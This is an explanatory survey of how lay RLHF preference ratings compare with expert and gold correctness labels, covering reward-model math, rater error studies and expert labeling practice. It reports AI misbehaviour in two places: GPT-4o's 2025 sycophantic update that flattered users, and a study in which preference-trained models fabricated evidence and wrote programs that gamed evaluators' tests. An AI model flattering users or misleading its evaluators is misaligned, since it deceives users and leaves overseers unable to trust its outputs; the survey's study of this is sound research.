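# Calibrating lay preference ratings against expert and gold-standard correctness labels

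## How ratings become a training signal, and what calibration can correct

Developers train AI assistants partly on human ratings. They first train a language model to predict text, then show people pairs of the model's answers and ask which they prefer, and finally adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many of the people are lay raters, meaning crowd workers or ordinary users without special knowledge of the subject. Lay raters can usually tell a clear answer from a muddled one, but often cannot tell whether an answer about a drug dose or a point of tax law is true.

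Calibration here means comparing lay ratings with gold labels, whose correctness has been established by other means, and using the comparison to adjust the ratings or the training. Gold labels may come from experts, a reference answer, or a mechanical check such as running code. It is an open question how far these adjustments make trained models favour correct answers, rather than only agree more closely with the typical rater. The answer depends on what happens to a rating after the rater submits it.

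### From preference pairs to scores

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the one a rater preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many models. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was the correct one.

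Developers gather such pairs from paid raters, who compare answers side by side, and from product users, who are sometimes shown two replies and asked to pick one. Users can also rate a single reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Some rating forms use a scale from "much better" to "much worse", but developers often reduce the grades to a simple choice before training. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, so both answers may be wrong or both may be right.

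The pairs then train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training consists of finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

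loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer already leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss.

Suppose many raters judge the same pair and a share p of them choose A. The average loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals p, which makes the score gap log(p / (1 − p)). An 80 to 20 split gives a gap of about 1.39, and an even split gives no gap. An answer's correctness affects the gap only through the raters' choices. Liu and colleagues note that pairwise data can identify only differences between scores, so there is no score above which an answer counts as correct. The basic formula also assumes that all raters choose by the same mechanism, whereas real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

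In the last step of RLHF the developer trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same pairs can train the assistant without a separate reward model. Their method, known as DPO, starts from a mathematical fact about the penalised objective. Write π_ref(y) for the probability that the starting model gives an answer y, π(y) for the probability under the trained model, and β for the strength of the penalty. The best possible trained model makes π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the score gives

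r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Two answers to one prompt share that last term, so it cancels when the expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss in the assistant's own probabilities:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

Each training step raises the model's implied score for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger the more the model's current ranking disagrees with the label. A wrong label therefore has the most effect where the model was most clearly right. For example, if the model's implied score for a true answer is two points above that of a false one, a label favouring the false answer gets a weight of 0.88 in the next step, while a label favouring the true answer would get 0.12. The reward-model loss has the same property.

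Rafailov and colleagues say that a model should be able to recognise a misconception that half of people hold, without asserting it in half of its answers on the subject. Preference training can produce that behaviour only if raters reject the misconception when they see it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, publicly showed what can go wrong when user approval carries too much weight. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI gave its account of how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated May 2.

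During training, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before launch, the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, and the company's automated evaluations showed no problems. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

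Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give largely the same account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. According to four of them, users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone said that the version felt off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage metrics. The reporters' account differs from OpenAI's on one point. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but the reporters, citing three employees, wrote that the tone team had opened a Slack channel to discuss it.

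The episode illustrates the problem more than it measures it, because nobody had checked the liked replies against gold labels, the update combined several changes, and the experts objected to manner at least as much as to factual errors. It does show that a very large number of ratings can share a bias, and that a developer who sees only the total may mistake that bias for quality.

### Why a lay label and an expert's label can differ

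A few days before the longer account, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference." OpenAI was describing the problem as partly a matter of taste, whereas the later account is mostly about a misleading signal. The difference matters for calibration because a lay rater and an expert can disagree through random error, shared bias, or a legitimate difference of taste, and these call for different treatment.

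Random errors are common and occur when a rater loses attention, misreads a sentence, or picks arbitrarily between two answers that look alike. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement among raters (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), cites a finding that people gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. These errors fall in both directions, so they tend to cancel out as more raters are added.

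Shared bias is an error that many raters make in the same direction. The case most relevant to correctness is raters' preference for fluent wrong answers, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "confidence bias". The remedies it lists include fact-checking and expert labels, but not more raters of the same kind. Shared bias need not come from raters' fixed traits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change raters' states during a session, and that the resulting distortion persists through the reward model into later training.

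Shared bias among raters is easy to mistake for noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recomputed its results after removing the most inconsistent raters. If those raters had merely been noisy, the averages should have stayed roughly the same. Instead, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that careless raters can err in the same direction. The figures do not carry over to factual errors, because a correct answer is harder to define for harm than for a date or a dose.

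Raters also disagree because their tastes differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In samples that the researchers read by hand, more than 75% of the disagreements involved things such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Factual error may still be a serious problem, because the study counted only disagreements, and a false statement that every rater misses produces none.

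Calibration against correctness labels is meant to correct mistakes about what is true. It is especially useful against bias that lay raters share, which adding more lay raters cannot remove. It can also measure and reduce random error, though more raters would help with that too. It should not be used to correct taste, because an expert's preference for terse answers is no more a gold label than a lay rater's preference for examples.

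In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that whether to test raters against gold labels depends on their role. Raters who judge whether a stated medication dose is right supply evidence about something that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so it makes sense to choose them for their knowledge. But there is no such independent standard for whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral. When the aim is to learn what a population prefers, Coyne argues, it is inappropriate to test raters against gold labels or require them to agree with one another. Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and handling each in its own way.

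A single click usually covers all of them. A rater may notice a small error and still prefer the answer that contains it because the rest is far clearer, and an expert might make the same choice. Comparing that overall preference with a correctness label would count a trade-off as a mistake. It is cleaner to ask experts which answer is correct, separately from which they prefer, and to apply the correction only to the correctness part of the rating. Raters' answers to the two questions are still closely related. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a person's judgment of an answer's correctness agreed almost perfectly with the same person's judgment of its overall quality. So when lay raters are wrong about the facts, their preferences are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

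### A worked example: 1,000 pairs

An invented example illustrates the difference between random error and shared bias. Lay raters judge 1,000 preference pairs, each with exactly one correct answer, and only correctness matters, not taste. In 600 plain pairs, style doesn't favor the false answer, and a rater picks the correct one 80% of the time. In the other 400, the confident-error pairs, the false answer sounds surer than the correct one, and a rater picks the correct one only 40% of the time. Researchers have measured how much a confident tone misleads raters, but the numbers here are chosen for easy arithmetic. One rater per pair yields 480 correct labels from the plain pairs and 160 from the confident-error pairs, or 64% overall.

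The obvious way to improve on this is to ask five raters about each pair and take the majority. Assume that they judge independently, so that within each type of pair one rater's slip makes another's no more likely. If each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵,

where the terms stand for three, four and five correct votes. For p = 0.8 this comes to 94%. For p = 0.4 it comes to 32%. The vote produces about 565 correct labels among the plain pairs and 127 among the confident-error pairs, which makes 692 in all, or 69%. The total has improved by five points, while the pairs that most needed correcting have got worse, from 40% to 32%.

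| Raters per pair | Plain pairs correct | Confident-error pairs correct | All 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 69% |
| 25 | over 99% | 15% | 66% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

With 25 raters the total has begun to fall again, and with an unlimited number it would fall below the total for a single rater. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem and its reverse. Enlarging a jury of independent voters makes its verdict more reliable if each voter is right more than half the time, but more likely to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. Coyne mentions Condorcet-style reasoning as a possible defence of reducing several ratings to one verdict on matters of fact, but notes reasons to doubt that more raters always strengthen the evidence. Confident-error pairs are one such reason. Xu and Jurgens similarly warn that on complex tasks the true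 experts among the raters may be outnumbered.

Skipping the vote does not solve the problem, because a reward model trained on single ratings does something similar to voting. Suppose the model is flexible enough to learn how raters behave on each type of pair, for instance by picking up on tone. It will then score the correct answer 1.39 higher in plain pairs and the false answer 0.41 higher in confident-error pairs. It therefore ranks all 600 plain pairs correctly and all 400 confident-error pairs incorrectly, as the bottom row of the table shows. Training on the five-rater majorities instead changes none of these rankings but widens the gaps to 2.79 and 0.77, nearly doubling the false answer's lead.

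Real reward models also make more confident predictions when trained on majority labels. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref twice, once on majority labels and once on every individual label. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the model trained on majority labels gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.66, compared with 0.58 for the model trained on individual labels. They were concerned that such models override differences of taste, but the arithmetic is the same when the majority is mistaken about a fact.

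If we knew which 400 pairs contained confident errors, we could side with the minority on each and be right on 68% of them, raising overall accuracy to 84%. But the votes alone don't identify these pairs, because a three-to-two vote for a false answer looks the same as one for a true answer. Methods that infer each rater's reliability from agreement with the others, beginning with Dawid and Skene's in 1979, start from these same votes. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the answers to find out which kinds of question the majority usually gets wrong.

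## How well lay raters detect factual errors

Several research groups have compared lay judgments of AI answers, and in one case of news articles, with gold labels. At one end of the range of results, raters judging AI answers did little better than guessing. At the other, small crowds judging news agreed with professional fact-checkers. Much of the difference depends on what the raters had to judge, what they could look up and how long they had.

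### How much a factual error lowers an overall rating

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, separately studied two things that an overall rating combines, whether raters notice a factual error and how much they mind it. They collected 900 outputs, made up of human-written reference answers and the responses of four language models asked to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They recruited raters through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. One group scored each output from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked each output for ten faults, including factual errors, departures from information in the prompt, irrelevance, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. The researchers collected four ratings per output, averaged the scores, and took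 the most common answer on each fault.

They then used Lasso regression, which drops predictors that add little, to estimate how many points each fault takes off the overall score with the other faults held constant. Six of the ten faults stayed in. Refusal lowered the score the most, while factual errors and departures from the prompt lowered it by much less. The four dropped faults each appeared in under 1% of outputs, so their removal does not mean that people would tolerate, for example, a harmful answer.

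The small weight on factual errors could mean that raters do not mind them or that they do not notice them. The regression cannot separate these explanations because lay raters also recorded the errors. If their records are unreliable, the estimated weight will be too small even for raters who care strongly about accuracy.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public feedback dataset whose 1,396 participants stated their priorities before rating any responses. On average, they rated the importance of factuality at 88.7 out of 100, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. However, their 29,347 ratings of responses, from late 2023, were at least as closely associated with length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not mentioned, as with text measures designed to match the stated priorities. Participants who gave an attribute high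 priority did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it. This suggests that people reward an impression of accuracy, but Chen and colleagues compared ratings with perceptions rather than correctness labels, so the study does not show how often that impression was right.

Hosking and colleagues gave raters some responses written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often than other outputs, even though they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters quickly form an opinion of the whole response, which then influences how they judge each fault.

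### Errors in a confident tone

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of the answers by putting a hidden instruction before the prompt. It told the model to sound uncertain, sound authoritative, use simple words or use complex ones, and some prompts had no instruction. New groups of raters scored the 1,500 outputs for quality, faults, assertiveness and complexity. Because an instruction about tone might also change how many errors a model makes, the three authors checked 300 examples themselves and used their own labels as the expert standard. The table gives the share of outputs, excluding refusals, in which the raters and the authors each saw a factual error.

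| Hidden instruction | Lay raters | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Lay raters reported the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, although the authors found about as many there as anywhere. Even if all their reports were correct, lay raters caught at most 21% of the errors with no instruction, 57% when the model sounded uncertain and only 9% when it sounded authoritative. These shares are the lay figure divided by the authors' figure. The 57% is partly due to the uncertain outputs, which were generally shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

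The expert labels are an imperfect standard because the authors, who designed the experiment and knew what they expected to find, did the labeling themselves. They concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. If they spread the 300 examples evenly across the instructions, each had about 60, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three outputs. That is too few to show that an authoritative tone makes models err more. The gap between the two groups of judges is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

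These raters also had better conditions than many. The researchers asked them directly about factual errors and told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. But the raters earned 60 pence per pair of outputs, and the median rater made over £13 an hour. That works out at less than three minutes to check two outputs for a whole list of faults, so few raters can have looked up much.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores (0.68), as did complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues note that the direction of cause is unclear, since good answers may strike people as more assertive. They also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another model whose answers earned the same quality scores. This suggests that preference training raises assertiveness faster than quality, but they call the evidence preliminary because the two models also differed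 in other ways.

If the pattern holds generally, confident-error pairs like those in the earlier 1,000-pair example are a real feature of preference data.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the same weakness using questions with known answers, so they did not have to rely on researchers' own judgment of the facts. Some were multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and the rest were trivia. Each of the 301 participants saw a model's answer with its explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The three models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. They got only 50% to 63% of the questions right because the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely.

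The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. If raters comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt chose the right one 59% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that a reward model would learn to score it only 0.36 points higher. Raters may do better when they see two answers side by side, since a contradiction between them suggests that one is wrong.

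In a further experiment, longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to count as evidence of an effect. Participants also trusted an answer much less when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Raters can therefore reasonably treat tone as evidence if it reflects how likely the model is to be right, but training that rewards assertiveness in itself would make tone useless for this purpose.

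Programmers also miss errors in answers about programming. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Participants in their user study overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 35% of the time, citing their thoroughness and polished language.

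Lay raters had even more trouble judging medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer questions that patients had sent to an online health service. Four physicians sorted the answers into high and low accuracy. In one of three experiments, 96 lay participants judged a mixture of these answers and doctors' replies, without knowing who had written which. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' replies. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant, but the high acceptance of low-accuracy answers suggests that laypeople are unlikely to reject bad medical advice.

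The physicians' accuracy labels may have been too harsh on the AI, in which case the lay participants were less credulous than the results suggest. An answer counted as low in accuracy if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers may have been doubtful rather than false. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' replies, whereas six others who did not know it saw no significant difference. GPT-3 is also an old model, and newer ones may make errors that are rarer but harder to spot.

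### Raters before and after preference training

These studies all measured how raters respond to a fixed set of answers. In training, the answers change in response to the ratings, so a model could learn to make the errors that raters miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people judge a model's answers from before and after such training.

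In the first task, the model answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with access to the story. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The gold labels came from readers with no time limit in the first task and from a full set of automatic tests in the second.

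The researchers used two reward models for the story questions. One was trained on users' general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, and the other on human judgments of arguments about such stories. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, after finding that evaluators usually wrote only a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
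|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. On story questions with the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the story questions both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. Wen and colleagues noticed that the trained models fabricated more convincing evidence, kept their arguments consistent, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others.

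Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the ICLR machine-learning conference. They found from the code that the reward models for the story questions never saw the story. The model in training saw only the opening, which did not contain enough information to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. If a model cannot work out the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, the model can learn little except how to sound persuasive. When they gave the full story to both models and trained a newer model with the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the original limits on the story text but kept the newer model, it learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

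Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of Wen and colleagues' study, so the evaluators' error rates still measure how well people judged those particular outputs. They also tested only one of the three settings, although they found that the programming prompts were often cut short as well. The claim that ordinary preference training makes a model this much more misleading has lost much of its support, but Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true correctness labels as the reward, which made the models more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

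### When small crowds match professionals

The best-known result in favour of lay raters comes from a study of news articles, *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021). The study used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had selected as popular, likely to mislead, or about civic or health topics. Each of 1,128 Americans saw the headlines and opening sentences of 20 articles and rated their accuracy without doing any research, taking about 36 seconds per article. Three professional fact-checkers each researched all 207 articles, spending up to 30 minutes on each article.

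The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. The researchers averaged the ratings of lay groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When participants could see who had published the article, eight were enough for a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not significantly below 0.62. Without the publisher's name, twelve were needed. With 26 raters and the publisher shown, 86% of the time the crowd ranked a true article above one that was not true. Ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article.

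The comparison with professionals makes the crowd look slightly better than it should, because the crowd is measured against the average of three fact-checkers, which is more stable than any one fact-checker's rating. The professionals also set a fairly low standard, since all three gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles. When they were unanimous, the crowd's ranking was right at least 90% of the time, compared with 74% to 78% on the other articles. Allen and colleagues warn that individual participants often misjudged a headline even when the crowd did well.

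Averaging helped greatly with news, but in Hosking and colleagues' second experiment lay raters missed most of the factual errors that the authors found, even with several raters per output. One likely reason is that Allen and colleagues describe most of their headlines as implausible, which gives every reader the same clue. A false sentence in an AI answer usually has the same grammar and tone as the true ones around it. The biases also differ. Political bias pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so a balanced crowd can cancel it, but no group of raters distrusts fluent answers and so offsets the bias towards them.

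### Search and AI assistance

In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people from Prolific checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to users. The raters could search the web and judged only whether the marked sentence was accurate. Their labels matched gold labels from more careful human raters 75.1% of the time. This figure covers both true and false sentences, so it is not the share of errors that raters caught.

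Taking the majority of about five ratings per sentence raised accuracy to 80.6%. If raters judged independently and every sentence were equally hard, five raters who were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that errors cluster on particular sentences. Some of these may be hard enough that raters split almost evenly, and on others most raters may make the same mistake. Voting does not remove these errors, even when raters have web search and are asked a direct question.

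An AI system that searched the web and checked each claim was 87.7% accurate, higher than the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where the system's confidence score was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Assigning those sentences to people and the rest to the AI gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people judge those 280 sentences. They split raters from the same pool into ten groups. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's search results and verbatim quotations from web pages were right 73.3% of the time, the only significant improvement. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85% where the AI was right but fell below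 that of unaided raters where it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Aided ratings are a better check on an AI judge when raters see only the evidence, because raters who defer to the AI's verdict reproduce its mistakes.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped on the hard sentences, and a display with the AI's verdict and confidence now made raters significantly worse. Jain and colleagues attribute the rise to practice. Spending longer on each sentence may also have helped, since raters completed about 25 sentences an hour in the first round and about 13 in the later round, aided and unaided together.

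### What separates good detection from bad

Asking raters directly about correctness helps, but it isn't enough. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters who had checked for faults gave overall scores that followed those faults more closely than the scores of people who had rated quality alone, so a list of possible errors does draw attention to them. But raters who used such a list in the second experiment still missed most of the factual errors that the authors found. The raters who did better, in the studies by Allen and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, judged only the accuracy of a headline or a single sentence. Choosing between two long answers takes much more work, because the rater has to find every factual claim, decide which are doubtful, check them, and then weigh any error against everything else.

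Sources help raters when they come from outside the answer. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the quotations were copied word for word from web pages, and they helped even when raters did not see the AI's opinion. Material supplied by the answer itself can mislead raters. Wen and colleagues describe an evaluator who was persuaded by statistics that the model had made up and presented as quotations. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which reports three rounds of human evaluation of several models, concludes that citations and fluent language can mask factual inaccuracies. A citation gives raters a reason to trust the answer, but they cannot tell whether that trust is deserved unless they have time to open the source.

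The time raters need depends on the material. Half a minute was enough for a headline, but three minutes was far too little for a story of several thousand words. The gold labels for those stories show that careful readers without a deadline could settle the same questions. Some of the raters' apparent inability to detect errors therefore results from how much the developer chooses to spend per label.

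Knowledge of the subject matters partly because it lets raters compare an answer with what they already know. Most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants lacked that knowledge. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after reading the model's explanation, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right only 33% of the time. In the news study, people who knew more about politics agreed more with the fact-checkers. Keeping only the better-informed half did not significantly improve a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the fact-checkers.

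Yet specialists also struggle when the claims are hard enough. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level researchers to check claims in long AI-written reports on questions from their own fields. Each had published on the topic as a first author, and full payment depended on passing hidden tests. The claims included 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly. They therefore missed more than a quarter of the planted errors, even if they got every genuine claim wrong.

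The specialists did much better as reviewers, reaching 90.9% accuracy after three further rounds. In each round, they read the verdicts and evidence of a stronger AI checker and decided whether to revise their own verdicts. They corrected themselves after a sound AI verdict on 22.4% of the known claims and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one on 2.8%. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attention, since they saw the same claims several times. For claims this hard, a single specialist's first verdict is too unreliable to serve as a gold label.

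## Collecting expert labels and using them to correct lay ratings

Even a specialist's first verdict on a hard claim can be wrong, so a developer who wants gold labels has to decide what to ask experts, how many should judge each answer, and how to settle their disagreements. The developer must also choose which answers to send, because experts can check only a small share of those that lay raters have judged. The developer can then measure how often the lay raters were wrong on the checked answers and use statistical corrections to extend that result to the unchecked ones.

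### What to ask the experts

Experts can judge correctness, overall preference or both. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) collected both for *Multimodal RewardBench*, a benchmark that tests reward models on answers about images. They offered specialists $250 an hour, and three experts judged each pair of open-ended answers, deciding whether each answer was correct and which was better. If the majority found exactly one answer correct, the pair became a test of correctness. If both answers were correct or both were wrong, it became a test of preference. Experts have to read both answers anyway, so the extra questions take little time, and the responses show whether experts and lay raters disagree about facts or taste.

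Judging each answer separately also reveals when both are wrong, which choosing between them would hide. Experts should still see both answers together so that they notice any contradiction. Yasunaga and colleagues discarded pairs if the three experts gave three different preferences or the majority saw no difference. That suits a benchmark, but a spot check should keep contested answers and label them as such. Dropping them would leave the easier cases and make lay raters look more accurate than they are.

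Overall preference is a poor substitute for correctness, even when experts supply it. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts, four of them with doctorates, rank long AI-written reports on computer-science questions. The experts spent 45 to 50 minutes on each comparison of three reports but agreed on only 55% of their overall preferences. Because they could also call a tie, chance agreement would be somewhat below 50%, but 55% is still low. How well an expert knew the topic also affected the judgments. Hwang and colleagues conclude that such rankings are best for comparing whole systems, where many judgments can be averaged. To learn about a particular quality, such as whether the citations support the claims, researchers need to ask about it directly.

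### How often experts agree

Hwang and colleagues also collected agreement figures from similar benchmarks. Agreement on overall preference ranged from 55% to 84% among the benchmarks that reported it as a percentage. The studies used different questions and compared different numbers of systems, so the figures do not show which experts were better.

Many studies report agreement between raters as kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored emotional-support replies on three qualities. Kappa was 0.80 for "soothe", 0.69 for "reframe" and 0.40 for "endorse". Because they scored only 60 replies, the plausible range for "endorse" is wide, from 0.04 to 0.64. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts made 1,050 judgments each and mostly agreed. The paper still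 warns against treating expert labels as ground truth, because some of the disagreements were reasonable.

Low agreement among experts can mean that a question has no single right answer, in which case there is no gold label to collect. It can also mean that the instructions are vague. After Yasunaga and colleagues clarified their instructions, agreement among their experts rose from 0.61 to 0.75 on correctness and from 0.63 to 0.75 on the comparison. It therefore makes sense to improve the instructions on a small trial batch before concluding that the experts really disagree.

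### Adjudication, tools and reference answers

Experts should first judge independently, because agreement means little if one of them has already heard the other's verdict. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, two annotators label the same material independently and must reach 90% agreement. They then discuss their differences using written guidelines rather than personal judgment, and pass unresolved cases to more senior teams. The annotators are professionals with bachelor's degrees rather than specialists, and they may use any tool to check facts.

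Such tools can make a large difference. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models on public preference pairs that people and AI judges had rechecked. In one experiment, the same annotators relabelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. The researchers measured how much each set improved a reward model with an initial average benchmark score of 71.0.

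| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
| Also the full verification procedure, with outside tools | +3.2 |

The full procedure required annotators to check facts with a search engine and run the code in programming answers. They could also get help from AI assistants but could not leave the decision to them. Before relabelling, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. The experiment does not show which tool mattered most. It also does not show how much of the gain was in factual accuracy, because the average includes preference and safety benchmarks.

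Reference answers can save experts from judging every response. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) started from 100 expert-written questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, each with a reference answer. Four language models produced 2,400 responses, and an AI judge compared them with the reference answers and with the legal passages that the models had been given. A fixed rule turned the judge's labels into 1,220 preference pairs. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from other AI judges' labels, 91.7% kept their direction and 1.2% reversed. The choice of judge therefore mattered little, but the judges could still share errors. The rule also ranks support from the passages above correctness, so a well-supported wrong answer can beat a correct one with weaker support. A developer who wants gold labels for correctness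 would have to rank correctness above support.

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Yasunaga and colleagues first used answer keys to find one right and one wrong response to each college-level and mathematics question in their benchmark. Experts then read the reasoning, and the researchers discarded 40% of the remaining examples because the experts found flaws in responses with the right final answer.

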